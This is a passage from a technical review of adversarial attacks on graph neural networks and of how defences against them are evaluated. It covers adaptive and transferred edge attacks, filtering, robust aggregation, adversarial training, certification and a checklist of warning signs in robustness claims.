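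Li and colleagues did not test any defences, but Zhou and colleagues tested RGIB against Nettack. At a budget of 60%, the attack lowered an undefended GCN's AUC on Cora to 0.701, while RGIB-SSL reached 0.805 and RGIB-REP 0.761. However, Nettack is designed to change a node's predicted class, and it was not adapted to RGIB. An attack on the link scores could be more harmful.

*IGA-LWP* (2026) presents a gradient attack that also targets link prediction, but for the strength of a link in graphs with weighted edges. Such attacks had received much less attention than attacks on predictions of whether a link exists.

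Attackers can add harmful edges to a graph without editing its existing parts. *LiSA* (Zhang, Dai and Yoshioka, 2025) adds a group of fake nodes that have no links to real users, designed so that a link recommender suggests them to chosen victims. If the victims accept, they create edges that mislead a node classifier. On a platform that recommends links, an error in link prediction can thus become a false edge in another model's input.

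### What uniformly random noise leaves untested

Random false edges are relatively easy for a link predictor to handle, because they look like the negative examples. Real errors often form a pattern that a model can learn. If a sticky bait protein has five real partners and 45 false ones, 90% of its positive labels are wrong. The model may learn from them that this protein binds to many others, and predict still more false partners for it. Adding random edges equal to 40% of the real ones makes about 29% of the positive labels wrong across the whole graph, but these errors form no such pattern.

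With random noise, the false edges in the input are also similar to those in the labels but otherwise unrelated to them. In real data, one faulty experiment can produce several false edges around the same protein. A random split then puts some of them in the input and others in the labels, where they seem to confirm each other. Agreement between the input and the labels is therefore weaker evidence of a genuine link in real data than in a simulation.

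Recent benchmarks have not filled this gap. Guo and colleagues include link prediction datasets in their safety benchmark, but they report edge-deletion results only for node classification.

### Keeping the test edges clean

If someone adds noise before splitting the edges, some of the test links are false as well. With a false share f, the measured AUC is

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-f)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{real}} + f\,\text{AUC}_{\text{false}}$$

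where the two terms on the right measure how well the model ranks real and false test links above negatives. Random false links rank no higher than negatives on average, so their AUC is about 0.5. With 40% noise, f is 0.29, and even a perfect model would measure only 0.86.

Systematic errors can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model has not learned the errors and has an AUC of 0.90 on real links and 0.50 on false ones. Another has learned them and has an AUC of 0.85 on real links and 0.95 on false ones. With the same f, the measured AUC is 0.79 for the first model and 0.88 for the second, although the first is better at finding real links.

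In a simulation, the remedy is to set the test edges aside first and add noise only to the training data, as Zhou and colleagues did. The experimenter must also decide whether to add noise to the validation edges, because leaving them clean gives each method an advantage that a user with only noisy data would lack.

With real data, someone has to check a sample of test edges independently of the cleaning method, for example by repeating experiments or reading the source texts. Testing only on edges that a filter accepted would favour that filter. The sample should come from all recorded edges, because the best-supported ones may mostly involve well-studied proteins or famous people. For *HeRE*, two annotators labelled 500 matches for choosing the cleaning method and another 500 for a final test. A similar sample of links could serve as test edges.

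Every copy of a test edge must be absent from all the training graphs. In an ordinary graph, this means removing both stored directions of the edge. Keinan and colleagues split their data by unique triple, because splitting by passage would have left other mentions of a test triple in the training data. Every cleaning method should be evaluated on the same test pairs, including those whose nodes lost all their edges during cleaning, because excluding them would hide one drawback of pruning. If the test uses difficult negatives, a sample of them should also be checked, because some may be real links missing from the database.

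## Testing whether a defence holds

In most of the tests so far, researchers chose harmful edges by attacking an undefended model, then tested the defended model on the same damaged graph. Such a transferred attack shows whether a defence copes with edges that harm a plain GCN. In an adaptive attack, researchers use knowledge of the defence to choose edges that harm the defended model itself, which usually does more damage.

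Even an adaptive attack gives only an upper limit on robustness. If it fails, a better attack may still succeed.

### The order of the tests

It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, because many claims fail before anyone needs to design a new attack. The first test is to compare the defence with a plain GCN tuned just as carefully. When Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned a GCN for robustness as well as accuracy, for example by widening its hidden layer from 16 to 64 units, it became substantially harder to attack. Tuning for accuracy alone can have the opposite effect. On Cora and Citeseer, Ngo and colleagues found that models chosen by validation accuracy were generally easier to attack than models with fixed settings. In one case, their misclassification rate was 15 points higher on average.

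The second baseline is an MLP trained on the same splits using only node features. Once the defended model's accuracy falls below the MLP's, discarding the graph works better than the defence.

Both comparisons need several datasets. In Mujkanovic and colleagues' tests, GRAND, a defence that trains on randomly altered copies of the features, held up well on Citeseer but less well on Cora ML. At least one graph should have low homophily, to expose defences like GNNGuard that remove nearly every edge from such graphs.

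The next step is to test the defence against transferred attacks, preferably of several kinds. These should include a naive attack, such as Ngo and colleagues' baseline, which picks edges by degree and features without gradients or a trained model. Against defended models, this baseline caused the most errors of all seven attacks in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. A defence that withstands a sophisticated transferred attack may therefore have withstood a weaker attack than this baseline.

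Attack success also depends on which nodes are targeted. In Ngo and colleagues' poisoning tests, attacks caused the model to misclassify only 5% to 28% of the nodes with the most neighbours, even without a defence. A test that allows the same number of changes for every target should therefore report results by degree (number of neighbours). Mujkanovic and colleagues instead set the number of changes in proportion to each target's degree, and attacks then succeeded about equally often on nodes with one neighbour and nodes with five.

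A defence that passes all these tests is worth the effort of an adaptive attack.

### Why a known filter can be avoided

Many defences remove or weaken edges with a property that distinguishes planted edges from original ones, such as low feature similarity. Researchers often find this property by studying a single attack, whose designers had no reason to avoid it because the model they targeted had no filter. Attackers who know the filtering rule can limit their search to edges that pass it.

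Many harmful edges can usually still pass the filter. In the version of Cora that Mujkanovic and colleagues used, about 2.5 million pairs of papers are on different topics. If a quarter of those pairs share at least one word, as in the earlier estimate, more than 600,000 cross-topic edges would pass GCN-Jaccard at a threshold of 0, and an attacker with a 5% budget needs only 253 of them. A GCN gives each of these edges the same weight as a genuine edge between nodes of the same degrees, so the filter doesn't reduce the damage from edges that pass it.

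An attacker can also adapt to defences that add a penalty to the training loss, by adding the same penalty to the attack loss and choosing edges that keep it low. *GPromptShield* (2026) concludes that a defence should not depend on a hand-picked property. It describes an alternative that treats planted edges as out of distribution, meaning unlike the data a model normally sees, and trains a detector on adversarially generated edges. Such a detector can combine many clues, but an attacker with a copy of it can still search for edges it misses, as with a simpler filter.

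Evading a filter can limit the harm an attack does. With LLM4RGNN, for example, edges that passed the language model did far less harm than ordinary Metattack edges. How much a filter helps therefore depends on how much harm the edges that pass it can do, which only an adaptive attack can measure.

### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Before running any experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues chose seven of the 49 published defences in their survey to attack. Most of the seven were the most cited in their categories. They are GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD, GNNGuard, Pro-GNN, GRAND, RGCN (which represents each node by a probability distribution) and Soft-Median-GDC (which replaces the neighbour average with a kind of median). Mujkanovic and colleagues left out adversarial training, partly because it needed a study of its own.

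Each defence was tested on Cora ML and Citeseer, with five splits of each graph. Some attacks changed up to 15% of the edges to target the whole test set. Others targeted a single node and changed up to twice as many edges as the node had neighbours. Both kinds were run before training in some tests and after training in others. The attacker knew the data, the model and its weights, and every part of the defence. For each limit on the number of edge changes, only the most damaging attack counted.

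How hard it was to adapt an attack varied a lot. A first working attack on GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour, because the attacker only has to skip edges that the filter would delete. GCN-SVD took three days. The gradients through its low-rank approximation are too unstable to guide an attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided the problem by using the r patterns that GCN-SVD keeps, $v_1, \dots, v_r$, to estimate how much of a new edge between nodes i and j would survive:

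$$w_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}, \qquad P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^\top$$

$P_{ii}$ is close to 1 if node i plays a large part in the strongest patterns and close to 0 if it hardly appears in them. To get usable gradients, the attack multiplies each new edge by $w_{ij}$ instead of recomputing the patterns. The most effective edges it added connected nodes with very many neighbours.

Adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by about 40% on average compared with standard transferred attacks. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others performed about the same. Only GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, and that advantage was smaller than originally reported.

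GCN-SVD failed completely. On Cora ML, its accuracy was below 24% after the attacker changed just 2% of the edges.

The added edges show how the attacks got past each defence. Against GCN-Jaccard, the strongest attacks used edges between nodes with some shared features. These edges joined nodes of different classes about as often as those used against a plain GCN, so the filter did not force the attacker to pick less harmful edges. Against GNNGuard, attacks connected nodes with very similar features and deleted more edges than usual, which no filter can restore.

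The comparison with the GCN may even overstate the defences' robustness. Many researchers have spent years developing attacks against GCNs, while each defence faced attacks that one team had only recently designed. Better attacks would probably lower the defences' results more than the GCN's.

### The area above the MLP

A single budget can favour one model by chance, and the area under a whole accuracy curve depends on where the curve stops. Mujkanovic and colleagues solve the second problem for attacks on the whole test set by counting only the area above the MLP's accuracy. If c(b) is the model's accuracy at budget b, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ the accuracy of the MLP, and $b_0$ the budget at which the two meet, the area is

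$$\int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\, db$$

The relative area under the curve (RAUC) rescales this area so that an MLP scores 0% and a model that is always right scores 100%.

In the following invented example, the MLP's accuracy is 60% and the attacker can change up to 15% of the edges.

| Budget | Plain GCN | Defence, transferred attack | Defence, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 76% | 76% |
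| 5% | 72% | 72% | 66% |
| 10% | 60% | 68% | 60% |
| 15% | 52% | 64% | 56% |
| RAUC | 20% | 25% | 12% |

The area between the GCN's curve and the MLP's is 90 for budgets from 0% to 5% and 30 for budgets from 5% to 10%. The curves meet at 10%, so the total is 120. A perfect model would be 40 points above the MLP over the whole range, giving an area of 600, so the GCN's RAUC is 120/600, or 20%. The defence looks better than the GCN under the transferred attack, but the adaptive attack reveals that it is worse.

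The measure also penalises a defence for lost accuracy on the clean graph. This did not disadvantage the most robust models, because models with higher clean accuracy also tended to have a higher RAUC. On a graph where the MLP nearly matches the GCN, such as Pubmed, the area is small for every model, so small errors in the MLP's accuracy can change the ranking.

### A reusable set of perturbed graphs

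Mujkanovic and colleagues released the damaged graphs from their strongest attacks so that developers can test new defences without designing an attack. If even one of these graphs removes a defence's advantage over a GCN, the defence is not robust in the worst case. Graphs made by attacking Pro-GNN were especially effective against other models.

A model that passes a test on a collection of graphs altered to attack other models may still be easy to break. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the strongest attack on a model was the one designed for it. If GCN-SVD had been a new defence, it would have partly passed a test built from the graphs for the other models. The collection also covers only two small citation graphs, and developers who tune a defence on it can no longer use it as an independent test.

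### Adaptive attacks that are too weak

An attack can fail for technical reasons even when the model is not robust. Most attacks follow gradients. If a defence deletes every edge below a threshold, slightly increasing the weight of such an edge changes nothing, so its gradient is zero and gives the attack no guidance. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore replaced or removed such steps while searching for harmful edges, then restored the full defence before measuring the damage. They also recommend a gradient-free check that tries every possible edge change around a target node, makes the most harmful one, and repeats.

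Random starting weights can also hide a defence's weakness. Edges chosen to poison Pro-GNN at first worked only if the defender trained with the same starting weights as the attacker. Searching for edges that worked against several trained copies at once largely solved this.

The result of an adaptive test depends on how strong the attack is. Entezari and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on GCN-SVD, their own defence, and it caused much less damage than the later one. *EdgePruner* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2023) describes its defence as immune to an adaptive attack. The method cleans graphs for models that learn without labels. It removes edges whose deletion should lower the training loss, taking into account how similar the two nodes' features are. Surviving one adaptive attack is better evidence than surviving a transferred one, but it doesn't establish immunity. The method also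 relies on the observation that attackers mostly add edges between dissimilar nodes, but an attacker can avoid such edges.

More recent work suggests that even the usual strong attacks miss much of the possible damage. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, note that a gradient estimates the effect of changing one edge slightly, whereas an attack changes several edges completely. Two changes that each lower the loss can raise it together. Their attack starts with many random sets of edge changes and measures the model's accuracy after each set. It keeps the most harmful sets, combines parts of them and makes some random replacements, then repeats the process. It needs only the model's outputs, so it can attack any defence without modification. On average, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack. It also improved when given more time or memory,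 while the earlier attack hardly did.

### Robust aggregation

Some defences keep the edges and try to limit what a few bad ones can do. Soft-Median-GDC, from Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, replaces the GCN's average with one that gives less weight to outliers. For each node, it first takes the median of every feature over the neighbourhood. It then multiplies the usual weight of neighbour u by a factor proportional to

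$$\exp\left(-\frac{c_u}{T\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

where $c_u$ is the neighbour's distance from that median and m is the number of features. A low temperature T puts nearly all the weight on neighbours close to the median, and a high one gives an ordinary average.

In the small example at the start, node v's plain average with two false edges was 0.31. The median of the same seven values is 0.6, and the soft version with T = 1 and equal starting weights gives 0.59. But with five false edges, v and its genuine neighbours make up only half the values, and the median falls to −0.3.

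A median tolerates bad neighbours only while they are a minority. For a node with one genuine neighbour, two false edges are enough to reach half. Soft-Median-GDC partly avoids this by first linking each node to up to 64 nodes in its wider surroundings, which gives the median more values.

A median's breakdown point, the share of bad values that can move it arbitrarily far, is 50%, but staying below that share gives only a limited guarantee. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020), which introduced an earlier method of this type, notes that the measure assumes outliers of unlimited size. An attacker who adds edges can connect a node only to existing nodes, whose features are limited. However, a small shift can change the prediction for a node near the classifier's decision boundary, and a breakdown point doesn't rule that out. When attacking single nodes protected by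 Soft-Median-GDC, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the most effective false neighbours were fairly similar to the target, probably because they stand out less.

Geisler and colleagues' defence is practical for larger graphs because it needs much less memory than earlier robust averages. They tested attacks on the whole test set in graphs of up to 2.5 million nodes.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the model while it learns. In every round, an attack finds harmful edges for the current weights, and the model then trains on the damaged graph:

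$$\min_\theta \max_{A'} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A', X)\big)$$

Early results for GNNs looked good, but Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, found that the tests were flawed because the models had already seen the clean test nodes and their edges during training. A model could store this clean graph and use it in place of any graph it received later. Attacks after training would then have no effect on it, even if it had learned nothing about handling bad edges in new data. Most of the earlier gains came from self-training, in which a model learns from predictions made for the test nodes on the clean graph.

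Gosch, Geisler and colleagues therefore kept validation and test nodes out of the training graph. They also used a more flexible model, GPRGNN, which makes a prediction from each node's own features and then mixes in the predictions for nodes one step away, two steps away and so on. Training sets the weight given to each distance, so the model can rely less on the graph if attacks make the edges unreliable.

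The table shows accuracy on Citeseer under attacks designed for each model, with a budget of 25%. The global attack can place its edges anywhere. At each node, the locally limited attack can change at most half as many edges as the node has neighbours.

| Model | Clean | Global attack | Locally limited attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0% | 38.0% | 45.3% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 72.9% | 52.6% | 61.5% |
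| GPRGNN, ordinary training | 74.2% | 45.9% | 50.8% |
| GPRGNN, trained on global attacks | 72.6% | 64.3% | 68.5% |
| GPRGNN, trained on locally limited attacks | 73.7% | 60.9% | 70.1% |

Adversarial training lost little clean accuracy here and clearly outperformed robust aggregation. Each version worked best against the kind of attack used in its training, so the training attack should resemble the expected threat. The gain was smaller on WikiCS, a graph of linked Wikipedia articles, where adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy under the global attack from 50.0% to only 54.1%.

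On a small social network, GPRGNN trained without local limits became robust by learning to ignore almost the whole graph. The table has no MLP result, but a model without edges reached 63.8% on Citeseer in Jin and colleagues' tests, which used a different split. The 70.1% in the last row therefore probably includes some benefit from the edges, but it is less clear whether the 60.9% and 64.3% do.

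Adversarial training carries no guarantee against attacks it wasn't tested on, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues' search has since outperformed the global attack in the table. Adversarial training also adds the computation of an attack to each training round. If the graph contained planted edges from the start, the model would train on variations of a poisoned graph, which could reinforce the damage.

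### Certificates

A certificate proves that no attack within a stated limit can change a prediction. One way to obtain a certificate is randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of the graph, adds and deletes random edges in each, runs the model on all of them, and takes the most common prediction as the final one. If its lead is large enough, a few planted edges can't overturn it, because they change the distribution of the random copies only slightly.

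Gosch, Geisler and colleagues used 100,000 random copies of the graph, deleting each edge with a probability of 60% and adding each missing edge with a probability of 1%. They measured certified accuracy, the share of nodes that a model classifies correctly with a guarantee that the prediction will stay the same under a given number of edge changes. On Citeseer, with up to three added edges, certified accuracy was 1.7% for a GCN, 62.0% for Soft-Median-GDC, and 69.1% for GPRGNN trained on attacks that limited the changes at each node. The guarantee is statistical, at a significance level of 5%, and covers changes made after training.

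An addition probability of 1% is high for a sparse graph. In a graph of 2,000 nodes, it gives each node about 20 random neighbours, while deletion leaves only 40% of the genuine ones. A model that is still accurate on such graphs can't be relying much on individual edges. An MLP ignores edges, so it would be equally accurate on every copy, and its certified accuracy would not fall as the number of planted edges grew. Certified accuracy should therefore be compared with an MLP baseline, just as ordinary accuracy should.

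Another method, which *AuditVotes* (2025) calls de-randomised smoothing, divides the edges into fixed groups. The model makes one prediction from each group, and the majority wins. Since each edge belongs to only one group, changing an edge can affect only one vote. If 20 of 30 groups vote for one class and 10 for another, the attacker has to switch five votes to force a tie, so the prediction is safe against up to four edge changes.

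More groups allow larger guarantees but leave fewer edges in each group. With 30 groups on Cora, the average node has about 0.13 neighbours in each group, so the model has to classify most nodes from their features alone. *AuditVotes* describes a trade-off between accuracy and robustness for both kinds of smoothing and aims to improve it.

Attackers can also target the certificates. Akhondzadeh and colleagues designed an attack to reduce the number of nodes that a certificate covers. This can leave the user with fewer guarantees, though it does not disprove any of them.

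### When a new edge should change the answer

All these tests count a changed prediction as a failure, but the change is correct if the new edges are real evidence that the node belongs to another class. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) uses the term over-robustness for when a model keeps its prediction after the node's correct class has changed.

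In the contextual stochastic block model, we can calculate exactly when this happens. With p at 0.63% and q at 0.15%, about 81% of edges join nodes of the same class, as in Cora. Each neighbour of known class then multiplies the odds in favour of that class by p/q, or 4.2. Node v from the small example has a feature of 0.2, σ = 1 and four class A neighbours. Its feature alone gives odds of about 1.5 to 1 for class A, and the four neighbours raise them to more than 460 to 1. Adding four class B neighbours brings the odds back to 1.5 to 1. With a fifth, class B becomes almost three times as likely as class A, so a model that still predicts A is wrong.

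The next table shows how often new edges to the other class change the most likely answer. Its first two columns give the accuracy of the best possible classifier with and without edges.

| Features only | With edges | 1 new edge | 2 new edges | 4 new edges | Degree + 2 new edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 66.6% | 99.4% |
| 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 14.1% | 47.0% | 80.5% |
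| 97.5% | 99.0% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 9.8% | 24.8% |

Nettack is usually allowed a number of changes equal to the target node's degree plus two. When node features are weak, attacks of this size can change which class is most likely, so a model that keeps its prediction under all of them is nearly always wrong about the most likely class afterwards. Accuracy does not require this over-robustness, because the best classifier combines high accuracy with robustness to changes that leave the most likely class the same.

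All the GNNs in the study were over-robust, meaning they kept their predictions even after the correct answer had changed. With weak features, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness lay beyond that point under a deliberately mild attack, which links a target to the most similar nodes of the other class. Under Nettack, the figure was 11.4%. Combining the GCN's predictions with label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges, reduced the figure under the mild attack to 20.9%. Adding label propagation did not lower test accuracy, and it often made the model more robust to genuine attacks.

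A model should follow new edges only if they reflect a real change in the node. Adding false citations to a paper doesn't change its topic, so a model should ignore them, however many there are. But if criminals take over an honest account and start trading with other fraudsters, the account has changed, and a detector should react. The block model treats every new edge as genuine evidence, so it fits the fraud example better than the citation example. Under strong attacks, the ranking of models was the same whether or not the researchers allowed for changes in the correct answer, but under weak attacks it could differ.

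### Adaptive evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests do not overturn the conclusion of Mujkanovic and colleagues. In the largest, published in May 2026, Ngo and colleagues ran more than 453,000 experiments and found that GNNGuard did best on homophilous graphs. Across three graphs and seven attacks, an average of 5.0% of its targets were misclassified when one edge was changed after training, and 5.9% when the edge was changed before training. But Ngo and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the defence, and they leave out attacks designed to get around it, so their results don't show how well GNNGuard would withstand such attacks.

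They did run one attack in two versions, one optimised against a standard model and one against the defended model, and found only marginal differences. Knowledge of the defence might help an attacker less than Mujkanovic and colleagues found, or the second version might have had the gradient problems described above.

*RGDM* (November 2026) reports a more direct test. RGDM generates additional graph structures for training, here for an existing defence called SG-GSR. The attacker knew about this step and used Metattack to change 25% of the edges after RGDM had produced the final graph. Adding RGDM still improved on SG-GSR alone on every dataset, by statistically significant margins. The attack is harsh in one way, because RGDM can't clean up edges added after it finishes, but the test doesn't cover an attacker who plants edges earlier to influence what RGDM generates. *RGDM* limits its conclusion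 to the tested attacks with 25% of edges changed.

Also in November 2026, *GPromptShield* still describes most existing defences as vulnerable to adaptive attacks. The clearest change is in the attacks. Developers can now use Akhondzadeh and colleagues' search as a strong test for any model, so a defence that passed an adaptive test before 2025 is worth testing again.

### Attackers with less knowledge, and errors without an attacker

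A worst-case test can be too strict. Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and data, so transferred attacks are also relevant to security. For example, a spammer may see only part of a social network and have no access to the trained weights. A simple filter may work well against such an attacker, as GNNGuard did in Ngo and colleagues' tests.

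Keeping a defence secret is unreliable protection, though, because GNNGuard and GCN-Jaccard are public and an attacker can guess that a platform compares features without knowing its exact threshold. Adapting an attack to GCN-Jaccard took half an hour, which also suggests that the rule itself adds little protection once someone has the data and a similar model. A defence should pass the adaptive test if an error would do serious harm and attackers can keep trying.

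If the bad edges are accidental, nobody is trying to get around the filter. A biologist cleaning a protein network needs to know whether the method removes the false interactions that a particular assay produces, and whether predictions improve on independently checked data. An adaptive attack would be a poor test of either. A method that fails such an attack may still be the best choice for this purpose, but it should not be presented as protection against attackers.

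### Warning signs in a robustness claim

| Warning sign | Check that exposes the problem |
|---|---|
| The "attack" adds random edges | Repeat the test with edges chosen to cause errors |
| All attacks were designed against a plain GCN | Attack the complete defended model |
| The GCN uses default settings while the defence is tuned | Tune both with the same number of trials |
| The results include no MLP | Train one on the same splits and mark where the defence falls below it |
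| Accuracy hardly changes under attack | Count the edges the model still uses, and retrain it without any |
| The model saw the clean test nodes before an attack at test time | Keep the test nodes and their edges out of training |
| The score covers only nodes classified correctly before the attack | Report accuracy on all test nodes, before and after |
| The paper reports one budget | Plot accuracy from zero changes to the point where the MLP is better |
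| The tests use only small citation graphs | Add a larger graph and one with low homophily |
| One adaptive attack failed, and the paper claims immunity | Try a search without gradients, several random starts and a longer run |
| Certified accuracy stays almost constant as the limit grows | Compare it with the certified accuracy of an MLP |
| The budget lets an attacker replace all of a node's neighbours | Limit changes per node, and ask whether the correct answer is still the same |
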